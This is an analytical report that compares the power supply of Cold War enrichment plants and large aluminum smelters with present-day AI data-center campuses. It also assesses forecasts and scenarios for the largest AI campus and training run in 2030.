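Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the form needed for weapons. The American plants raised that share by gaseous diffusion, in which compressors force a uranium gas through barriers with microscopic holes. Molecules containing uranium-235 are lighter and pass through slightly faster. Reaching 90% uranium-235 takes about 3,000 stages in series, according to Jordan's *The Oak Ridge Gaseous Diffusion Plant* (1967). The compressors used so much electricity that it made up 85 to 90% of operating costs, according to History Associates' *History of the Production Complex* (1987).

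By mid-1945, transmission equipment could supply the wartime site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, with up to 310 MW, according to a history of the Army's role in the atomic bomb project cited in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*. That is roughly 1% of what the country generated at the time. The article shows that an old claim that the site used about 14% of all US electricity is far too high. Oak Ridge became a gigawatt load only in the 1950s, after three more diffusion plants opened there.

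The Korean War prompted the Atomic Energy Commission to look for a second site. In its 1950 survey, the commission considered only regions that could supply 330 MW immediately and 750 to 1,000 MW from new power plants later. It chose Paducah, Kentucky, that October, before it had a power supplier. It rejected one company's bid because the transmission distance was too great. One commissioner objected to using the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal utility, because he wanted Paducah's power supply to be independent of Oak Ridge's.

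The AEC accepted TVA's proposal anyway. In May 1951 it signed a second contract with a group of private utilities, which agreed to build a power plant seven miles from the site. Another commissioner later complained that the AEC should have chosen the site and the power supplier together.

Paducah eventually had four switchyards that could support up to 3,000 MW, according to the Department of Energy. This is three times the top of the range in the 1950 survey, but it is the equipment's capacity rather than a measured load. Some of that capacity may date from a program that upgraded all three enrichment plants between 1973 and 1983. In 2011 and 2012, near the end of its life, the plant drew between 900 and 1,750 MW, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2013).

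### Portsmouth and its two power stations

The plant near Portsmouth, Ohio, has the clearest record of how long it took to supply such a load.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 16, 1952 | President Truman authorizes another expansion of uranium production |
| August 12, 1952 | The AEC announces the site |
| October 1, 1952 | Fifteen utilities form the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation (OVEC) |
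| October 15, 1952 | OVEC signs a 25-year contract to supply 1,800 MW continuously |
| November 18, 1952 | Construction of the enrichment plant begins |
| December 8, 1952 | Hastily built 138,000-volt lines bring the first construction power |
| 1954 | The first section starts production |
| February 1955 | The Kyger Creek power station starts operating |
| 1955 to 1956 | The six units at the Clifty Creek power station start operating |
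| March 1956 | The enrichment plant reaches full operation |

The Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant went from power contract to full operation in three years and five months. The Department of Energy's *The Role of the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Cold War History* (2017) says the plant was six months ahead of schedule and cost $750 million, below the original estimate of $1.2 billion.

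OVEC built both power stations for this one customer. Kyger Creek, in Ohio, had five coal-fired units of 214 MW, and Clifty Creek, in Indiana, had six, for a combined capacity of 2,354 MW. With two units out of service, the stations could still produce 1,926 MW, almost the 1,950 MW that the contract grew to in 1956. OVEC says they were the largest power plants private industry had ever built. No units of that size had run at such high steam pressure and temperature before, so the company did not save time by copying a proven design.

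The power reached Portsmouth over 345,000-volt lines, part of a new network of 776 circuit miles. The Department of Energy describes two rows of towers, each row carrying two circuits, with a capacity of about 1 GW per circuit over 50 to 75 miles. If one row had failed, the other could have carried about 2 GW, enough for the entire plant.

The water Portsmouth evaporated provides a check on its load. Like a data center, an enrichment plant turns nearly all its electricity into heat. Portsmouth's cooling towers released 20 million gallons of water vapor a day, and evaporating that much water takes about 2.1 GW of heat. The gallon figure is rounded, but it suggests that the plant drew close to its contracted power.

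Portsmouth started production before either power station was ready, so it must have used power from existing plants at first. The AEC had planned for this. History Associates report that the Ohio Valley was the only candidate region with enough power for the interim period. The valley also had enough industry to absorb the electricity if the government closed the plant, which reduced the cancellation fees the AEC would owe. OVEC supplied the site until 2003, and Kyger Creek still generates 5.2 TWh a year for other customers, according to GridInfo's *Kyger Creek* (2026).

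Portsmouth was the AEC's third choice. Business and civic groups in Louisville opposed a plant there, and unions in Cincinnati demanded double pay for second-shift work. Unions in the depressed Portsmouth area wanted the jobs and agreed not to strike over most issues.

The Department of Energy says Portsmouth had about the same production capacity as the expanded Oak Ridge plant. If Oak Ridge needed about as much power for the same output, it also drew roughly 2 GW. The reading notes *Making of the Atomic Bomb; Dark Sun* quote the historian Richard Rhodes as writing that the Atomic Energy Commission used 6.7% of US electricity by 1957. That works out to an average of about 5 GW, mostly for the three enrichment plants, which supports the Oak Ridge estimate. The same share of US generation in 2023 would be 32 GW.

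### Aluminum smelters

A smelter makes aluminum by running a large current through aluminum oxide dissolved in molten salt. Each tonne takes about 14 MWh, or somewhat more in older plants, so a smelter that produces a million tonnes a year draws about 1.6 GW on average.

**Bahrain.** Aluminium Bahrain (Alba) opened in 1971 with a capacity of 120,000 tonnes a year. By 2023 it was producing about 1.6 million tonnes a year at one site, which takes about 2.6 GW. Its latest production line added about 0.9 GW of demand. The company approved the line in 2015, built a 1.8 GW gas-fired power plant for it, and had the line running fully in 2019.

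Construction of the Al Taweelah aluminium smelter in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates, began in 2007. The first phase started production at the end of 2009, and the second was complete in 2014. Later improvements raised output to about 1.5 million tonnes a year, which requires about 2.4 GW. The smelter has its own gas-fired power plant with a capacity of about 3.1 GW.

The aluminium smelters at Bratsk and Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, Russia, each produce about a million tonnes a year with older, less efficient equipment, so each needs about 1.7 GW. The Soviet government built them beside large hydroelectric dams. Bratsk's dam has a capacity of 4.5 GW and began generating in 1961, five years before the smelter opened.

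China makes more than half of the world's aluminum, but company totals there can overstate the load at a single site. China Hongqiao, one of the largest producers, has capacity for over 6 million tonnes a year, which takes about 10 GW spread over several sites. The company built its own coal plants and local grid in Shandong province and has since moved some production to Yunnan for its hydropower. In dry years, Yunnan has ordered smelters to cut production.

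Cost is one reason to build a smelter beside its own power plant, since electricity is often a third or more of the cost of aluminum. Another is reliability, because if the current stops for more than a few hours, the metal and salt solidify in the cells, and restarting them can take months. A smelter can also be too large for a small country's public grid. Alba's load equals roughly 70% of the peak demand of all other customers in Bahrain. In Siberia, the dams were built first, and the smelters followed to use their power.

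### The loads side by side

| Site | Load at the meter | Time to reach it | Source of power | Size relative to the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | about 2 GW | In stages from 1943 to the mid-1950s | TVA | With Paducah, about half of TVA's output |
| Paducah | up to 3 GW | In stages from 1950 | TVA and a dedicated private plant | Included above |
| Portsmouth | 1.95 GW | 3.4 years from the power contract | Two dedicated coal plants | About 2.5% of US generation |
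| Alba | 2.6 GW | About 50 years; the last 0.9 GW took 4 | Own gas plants | 70% of other demand in Bahrain |
| Al Taweelah | 2.4 GW | 7 years for the two main phases | Own gas plant | 15% of Abu Dhabi's peak |
| Bratsk | 1.7 GW | In stages from 1966 | Nearby dam | About 5% of Siberia's peak |
| New Carlisle | 1.2 GW | 2.7 years from groundbreaking | Grid | Under 1% of PJM's peak |
| Colossus 2 | 1.7 GW | 1.8 years from groundbreaking | Gas turbines | No utility power as of May 2026 |

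*Smelter loads are averages estimated from output before the 2026 war with Iran. Paducah's figure is switchyard capacity. New Carlisle's figure is for early November 2026, at a PUE of 1.2. The figure for Colossus 2 uses Epoch AI's later estimate of 1,246 MW of IT power at the end of that month, at a PUE of 1.4.*

At the end of 2026, the largest AI campus was still a smaller load than Portsmouth was in 1956. Epoch AI projects that Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin will have 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. At a PUE of 1.4, it would need about 3.2 GW at the meter, more than any other site in the table. At 1.2, it would need 2.7 GW, about as much as Alba. Industry therefore has experience with sites of roughly 2 to 3 GW, but none of these examples comes close to the 5 GW or more that some developers have proposed.

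### How fast a dedicated supply can grow

OVEC's power stations had almost the same total capacity as the first three gas plants for Meta's Hyperion campus. Entergy will take four to five years to complete those plants, while OVEC took less than three and a half years from the contract to full supply, even though it also had to build a long-distance transmission network.

The project had advantages that an AI company would struggle to reproduce. The federal government was the customer, considered the plant urgent for national security, and signed a 25-year contract. The project also faced far fewer environmental reviews than a developer would today. Labor was plentiful enough that 22,500 people worked on the enrichment plant at the peak in 1954, and about 5,400 more worked on the two power stations.

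The more recent West County Energy Center in Florida took longer, receiving its construction permit in March 2006 and reaching completion in July 2011. It is one of only two US power plants above 3 GW built since 2000, according to Epoch AI. A company that signed a contract in December 2026 and matched OVEC's pace would have its full supply of about 2 GW in May 2030, but at the Florida plant's pace it would not have that supply until after the end of 2030.

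AI companies can move faster because they can rent mobile turbines, as SpaceX did, and can afford expensive power. An enrichment plant or smelter can't compete if its electricity costs are high, so its owner has to wait for a cheap supply.

Most of the older sites grew in stages, and the AEC designed Portsmouth so that each unit could start while construction continued around it. Portsmouth reached full power no more than two years after production began, so it added at least 70 MW a month on average. Colossus 2, the fastest-growing AI campus, has added about 105 MW a month since it opened, assuming a PUE of 1.4. Heavy industry approached that pace 70 years ago, and Colossus 2 has kept it up for only about a year so far. To grow from 1.7 GW at the meter in late November 2026 to 5 GW at the end of 2030, it would have to add almost 70 MW a month for four more years.

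### Where the comparison breaks down

The older loads were steadier from second to second than AI training. Diffusion compressors ran continuously, and smelters hold their current nearly constant, so their power plants did not have to follow repeated swings of hundreds of megawatts. Portsmouth and Alba show that a power system can deliver 2 GW or more to one customer, but they provide little evidence on whether it could tolerate an unsmoothed training run of that size.

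In other respects an AI campus is easier to supply. A training run can pause, whereas a smelter can't go long without power, so a campus needs less spare generation than OVEC built. A campus can also be built almost anywhere with power and a fast data connection, while a smelter needs transport for large quantities of ore and metal.

The parties bearing the risk of building power plants have also changed. The AEC was a government agency with a 25-year contract, and several of the smelters had state owners, whereas Meta's contract with Entergy runs for 15 years. Kyger Creek and Clifty Creek found other customers after 2003 because they were in an industrial region with a strong grid. A 5 GW plant in a remote county might not find any, so its owner or lenders may ask for a longer commitment than an AI company wants to make.

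The table also leaves out projects that were never built. In the early 1950s the AEC planned for a fourth diffusion site but never built one, and it later increased production by upgrading the other three. Proposals for smelters have failed too, often because the developer could not get cheap power. The sites in the table can show that a load of 2 or 3 GW is possible, but not how often an announced project of that size gets built.

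## Forecasting the largest campus of 2030 and its largest training run

Published forecasts for 2030 range from 1 GW on a single campus to 100 GW for a single training cluster. Forecasters have estimated how much power developers will want, extrapolated from the growth of past clusters, or judged how much power anyone could deliver to one place.

### Forecasts based on demand

EPRI and Epoch AI published the most detailed demand forecast in August 2025. They started from the largest training runs of early 2025, which needed about 100 MW, and calculated how fast power would have to grow to keep up with training FLOP. They assumed that each year FLOP would grow by a factor of 3.6 to 4.9, hardware efficiency by 1.33 to 1.52 and run length by 1.1 to 1.2. They combined these rates at random and found that power would grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 a year, with a central value of 2.6. The largest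 run of 2030 would then need 4 to 16 GW, including cooling.

That range reflects uncertainty about the growth rates but not about whether anyone can supply the power. Epoch AI warned that so much growth might not be feasible by 2030, especially at the upper end. The method also assumes that developers will build bigger clusters if they stop making runs longer. They might instead accept slower growth in FLOP, which would also slow the growth in power.

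The main input has also become harder to check. Grok 3, released in February 2025, took about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest run had grown 4.2 times a year from there, it would have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026, but the largest known run was still Grok 4's, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers publish little about their training, so larger runs may well exist.

The research organization RAND also started from training compute. In 2025 it forecast that one site might need as much as 1 GW for training by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030, as quoted in TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*. A site first reached 1 GW in 2026.

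In *Build AI in America* (2025), Anthropic expected a single frontier model to need a 2 GW data center in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. Colossus 2 is on course to reach 2 GW in time, since Epoch AI projects 1,531 MW of IT power there in February 2027, or about 2.1 GW at the meter. No campus that Epoch tracks is due to reach 5 GW in 2028.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the highest forecast in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the largest training cluster to need 1 GW in 2026, 10 GW in 2028 and 100 GW in 2030, which he put at over a fifth of US electricity production. The 2026 figure was about right, but the largest campus due in 2028 will need only about 3 GW.

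### Forecasts based on past clusters

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, measured growth in the clusters themselves. They collected data on about 500 systems, each on one campus, and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating. The power these systems needed had doubled about every 13 months since 2019. The paper extended this trend from Colossus 1, which needed 300 MW in March 2025, to 2 GW in June 2028 and 9 GW in June 2030. The 2030 cluster would have two million chips and cost $200 billion, plus about $90 billion for the buildings.

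The forecast was too low for its first year, giving 600 MW for June 2026, when Colossus 2 had 946 MW of IT power alone. Its 2 GW for 2028 is also below the roughly 3 GW now due at the largest site. Reaching 9 GW in 2030 would be harder, because power would have to triple in about two years.

The researchers themselves doubted the 9 GW figure. They thought that the industry could probably supply enough chips and money but that a 9 GW site would face severe problems with permits and equipment. They expected developers to spread training over several sites instead. Their forecast is close to RAND's, but the agreement is weak confirmation because Konstantin Pilz led both studies.

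### Forecasts based on supply

In 2024, Epoch AI judged that utilities and power plants could deliver 1 to 5 GW to a single campus. The low end came from Amazon's contract for 960 MW from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the high end from reports that OpenAI and Microsoft were planning a 5 GW site. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility company, had said that places for a 1 GW data center existed but a 5 GW site would be hard to find. Epoch thought a local power supply above 10 GW was unlikely, because that would nearly match its projection for all the data centers in Northern Virginia in 2030.

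Judgments like these can go out of date quickly. When Epoch AI published *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* in October 2025, it knew of no planned AI data center with more than 1 GW of off-grid generation. By mid-May 2026, the turbines supplying Colossus 2 totaled about 1.3 GW.

IFP, a US think tank, used American companies' plans to forecast that the largest clusters of 2030 would have about one million chips and use about 5 GW, if enough power was available. Colossus 2 already had 440,000 chips in June 2026. A million chips of the same type would need about 2.3 GW of IT power, so a developer could reach a million chips well before it reached 5 GW.

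| Forecast | Power in 2030 | IT power at a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, training cluster | 100 GW | 71 to 83 GW |
| EPRI and Epoch AI, training run | 4 to 16 GW | 2.9 to 13 GW |
| Pilz and colleagues, cluster on one campus | 9 GW | 6.4 to 7.5 GW |
| RAND, single location | 8 GW | 5.7 to 6.7 GW |
| IFP, cluster | 5 GW | 3.6 to 4.2 GW |
| Epoch AI (2024), campus | 1 to 5 GW | 0.7 to 4.2 GW |

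*The last column assumes that every forecast includes cooling.*

### Extending the record for campus power

The growth of the record since 2024 gives a much higher figure than most of these forecasts. Starting from 946 MW in June 2026, growth of 2.3 times a year gives:

946 MW × 2.3^3.55 ≈ 18 GW on January 1, 2030

946 MW × 2.3^4.55 ≈ 42 GW on December 31, 2030

Growth of 1.9 to 2.7 times a year, the 90% confidence interval for the growth rate, would lead to 18 to 87 GW by the end of 2030. Epoch AI stops its own extrapolation in July 2028, at 5.5 GW, with a 90% prediction interval of 3.0 to 9.9 GW.

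A 42 GW campus in 2030 is not credible. It would hold 18 million chips like those at Colossus 2 and cost about $1.6 trillion, based on Epoch AI's cost estimate for the Texas sites. It would need 50 to 59 GW at the meter, while EPRI and Epoch AI expected all US AI data centers together to need a little over 50 GW.

The campuses now under construction fall short of the trend. Colossus 2 should reach 90% of the trend's value in February 2027, but the three campuses due to set records in 2028, Meta's Hyperion, New Carlisle and Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach only about half. All three lie between the 2nd and 3rd percentiles of the prediction interval. Epoch also fitted a line with one bend to the six past records and five projected ones. The bend came where the projections begin, and growth after it was 1.5 times a year. At that rate, starting from Fairwater's 2,263 MW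 in May 2028, the record would be 4.4 GW at the start of 2030 and 6.6 GW at the end.

Epoch calls these projections "at most weak evidence" of a slowdown. There are only 11 data points, and given measurement errors, past growth could have been as low as 1.5 times a year. At that rate, all five projected sites would fit the historical trend.

The list of future sites may also be incomplete. Epoch AI adds a planned campus only after construction has started. Colossus 2 set a record 16 months after workers began clearing the land, so a campus that breaks ground in early 2027 could in principle set one in mid-2028. Epoch still believes it has found most of the record-holders through 2028.

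The slowdown is probably real, because none of the power supplies described so far comes close to what the trend requires by May 2028. A campus on trend would need about 4.6 GW of IT power by then, or 5.6 to 6.5 GW at the meter. Construction delays would make the slowdown sharper.

Even 6.6 GW at the end of 2030 looks too high. Growing from Fairwater's planned size to 6.6 GW would mean adding about 137 MW a month for more than two and a half years, almost twice as fast as Colossus 2 has grown since it opened.

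### Campuses due by 2030

Epoch AI tracks nine campuses that should reach at least 1 GW of IT power, all by the end of 2028 if they keep to Epoch's dates.

| Campus | IT power at full size | Due | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | May 2028 | 3.7 to 5.1 million |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,925 MW | March 2028 | under 3.7 million |
| Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 MW | End of 2028 | 5.1 million |
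| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | 1,632 MW | Early 2028 | 3.7 to 5.1 million |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,531 MW | February 2027 | under 3.7 million |
| Stargate Shackelford, Texas | 1,400 MW | November 2028 | 3.7 to 5.1 million |
| QTS Cedar Rapids, Iowa | 1,133 MW | November 2027 | 3.7 million |
| Google Goodnight, Texas | 1,006 MW | October 2027 | under 3.7 million |
| Stargate UAE | 1,000 MW | January 2028 | about 2 million |

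*The ranges and upper limits follow from Kiplinger's ranking of the five largest sites by computing capacity, assuming that its Texas site is Shackelford.*

Another seven campuses have full sizes between 820 and 990 MW. After 2028 the data contain only two expansions, to 528 MW at one site and 220 MW at another. Most campuses that will open in 2029 and 2030 have not started construction, so Epoch would not list them yet. The tracked sites therefore give a rough lower bound for 2030.

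Stargate New Mexico ranks third in power but first in computing capacity, measured in H100-equivalents. Its projected capacity works out to 5.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s per IT watt, at the top of the estimated range for Nvidia's Rubin chips. New Carlisle ranks second in power but outside the top five in computing capacity because it uses older Trainium2 chips.

A larger campus could come from an expansion or a new site:

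| Route | IT power at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| Hyperion, with half of its second group of gas plants | 2.6 GW |
| Colossus 3, if SpaceX breaks ground in early 2027 | 1.4 to 3 GW |
| New Carlisle, adding 40 MW a month after March 2028 | 3.3 GW |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, adding 40 MW a month after May 2028 | 3.5 GW |
| Colossus 2, adding 75 MW a month from now on | 4.9 GW |

The last three rows go beyond the expansions that Epoch tracks, so the owners would need more power and perhaps more land. At 4.9 GW, Colossus 2 would draw about 6.9 GW at the meter, more than five times the turbine capacity it had in May 2026.

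A campus that breaks ground in January 2028 and is built as fast as Colossus 2 would have about 2.2 GW at the end of 2030, slightly less than Fairwater is due to have in 2028. To have more power than the known sites, a new campus must therefore break ground in 2027 or be built faster than any so far.

### Training on several campuses

A training run can span several campuses or use only part of one. EPRI points out that a company may build a larger site than it needs so that it has the option of a very large run.

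Epoch AI's design for a 10 GW training run uses 23 sites linked by a 4,800 km fiber network. Each site would be near a gas plant in the eastern United States with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. With 3.7 million Nvidia GB200 chips at 30% utilization, the run would reach 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days.

Each site would process a share of every batch of training data proportional to its computing power, and the sites would combine the resulting changes to the model before starting the next batch. Each batch would have about 1.1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and take almost five seconds to process.

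The design assumes a model with 72 trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. At 16 bits each, one set of changes is 1.15 × 10^15 bits. Links that carry 6 × 10^15 bits a second could send that in 0.19 seconds, plus 0.024 seconds for the signal to travel. Even if the chips sat idle during the exchange, it would add less than 5% to the time needed to process the batch. Epoch estimates that the network would cost $410 million, under 1% of the cost of the data-center buildings.

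The batch size is the most questionable assumption, because Epoch extrapolated it from much smaller runs. DeepSeek V3 used batches of at most 63 million tokens. Processing a batch that small would take only about 0.27 seconds, and waiting for the exchange would make the run take nearly twice as long. Faster links could recover most of the lost time, since the travel time is short.

Developers already train across separate sites, though on a smaller scale. Google trained versions of Gemini across data centers in more than one metropolitan area, and has reportedly built linked clusters 15 to 50 miles apart. Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, says Microsoft has signed fiber contracts worth more than $10 billion to connect its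 data centers. Microsoft plans to link sites such as Fairwater across regions for training.

All of this depends on dedicated fiber. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* calls it unlikely that groups training over the public internet will gather enough computing power for a frontier model this decade. A typical home connection uploads about 60 million bits a second, a hundred-millionth of the speed in Epoch's design.

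Epoch expects companies to enlarge single sites before spreading training runs across several. A distributed run has more points of failure, and engineers must coordinate the work and save copies of the model across all the sites. The company also needs permits and construction workers in many places. A single campus is also a safer investment, because a future training method might require more communication than long-distance links can handle. The developer Crusoe says its 1.8 GW project in Wyoming is designed to grow to 10 GW.

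For runs above 10 GW, Epoch expects developers to link sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each. A developer that can link sites well has less reason to wait for 5 GW in one place. Progress in distributed training therefore makes very large runs more likely and very large campuses less likely.

OpenAI could benefit most from linking campuses. The seven US Stargate sites are due to have about 6.9 GW of IT power by the end of 2028, four times the capacity planned for New Mexico. If OpenAI linked them all and used them for one 180-day run, the run could reach nearly 2 × 10^29 FLOP. But OpenAI will need many of those chips for other work.

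### Three cases for the end of 2030

The next table gives three cases for the largest campus on December 31, 2030. The low and high cases are meant to span a rough 80% range, with a 10% chance that the largest campus is smaller than the low case and a 10% chance that it is larger than the high case. These probabilities are judgments, not the output of a model.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
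| IT power | 2.3 GW | 3.5 GW | 5 GW |
| Facility power | 2.8 to 3.2 GW | 4.2 to 4.9 GW | 6 to 7 GW |
| Peak 8-bit FLOP/s per IT watt | 4 × 10^12 | 6 × 10^12 | 7 × 10^12 |
| H100-equivalents | 4.6 million | 11 million | 18 million |
| Whole campus for 180 days | 5 × 10^28 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^29 FLOP | 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Half of the campus for 100 days | 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP | 3 × 10^28 FLOP | 5 × 10^28 FLOP |

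*Training runs assume 35% utilization.*

In the low case, Fairwater reaches its planned size and no larger campus opens. This could happen if Hyperion's second group of gas plants is late, Arizona delays or rejects Colossus 3, and developers link medium-sized sites instead of enlarging one. The efficiency figure is within the range that Kiplinger's ranking implies for Fairwater. Stargate New Mexico would have less power but could support a slightly larger run, because its 5.1 million H100-equivalents would give about 5.5 × 10^28 FLOP in 180 days.

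In the middle case, the largest campus keeps growing by 40 MW a month after May 2028, as New Carlisle has done since it opened. That campus could be Fairwater or Hyperion, which could also reach 3.5 GW if Entergy finished most of the second group of plants on time. Chips added later would be about twice as efficient as the earlier ones, raising the campus average to about 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt. Based on Epoch's cost estimate, the campus would cost about $130 billion.

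The high case requires one campus to add capacity at the pace of Colossus 2 until the end of 2030. The $190 billion cost would probably not prevent this, since it is less than a fifth of the $1 trillion that companies may soon spend on AI each year. But the owner would need 6 to 7 GW at one site, about as much as the largest US power plant can generate. To get that power in time, the owner would need to have most of the turbines on order by now, or a utility already building the plants and power lines.

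The campus would allow a training run about 100 times as large as Grok 4's in the low case, about 230 times in the middle case, and about 380 times in the high case. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, the size Epoch's 2024 report projected for 2030, would take about 315 days on the middle-case campus, or about 160 days on two such campuses linked together.

A 180-day run that starts on the last day of 2030 ends in mid-2031. To finish by the end of 2030, the developer would have to start in early July with the chips installed by then. That would make the run about 7% smaller in the middle case and about 9% smaller in the high case, or slightly smaller still if the chips installed later are the most efficient ones.
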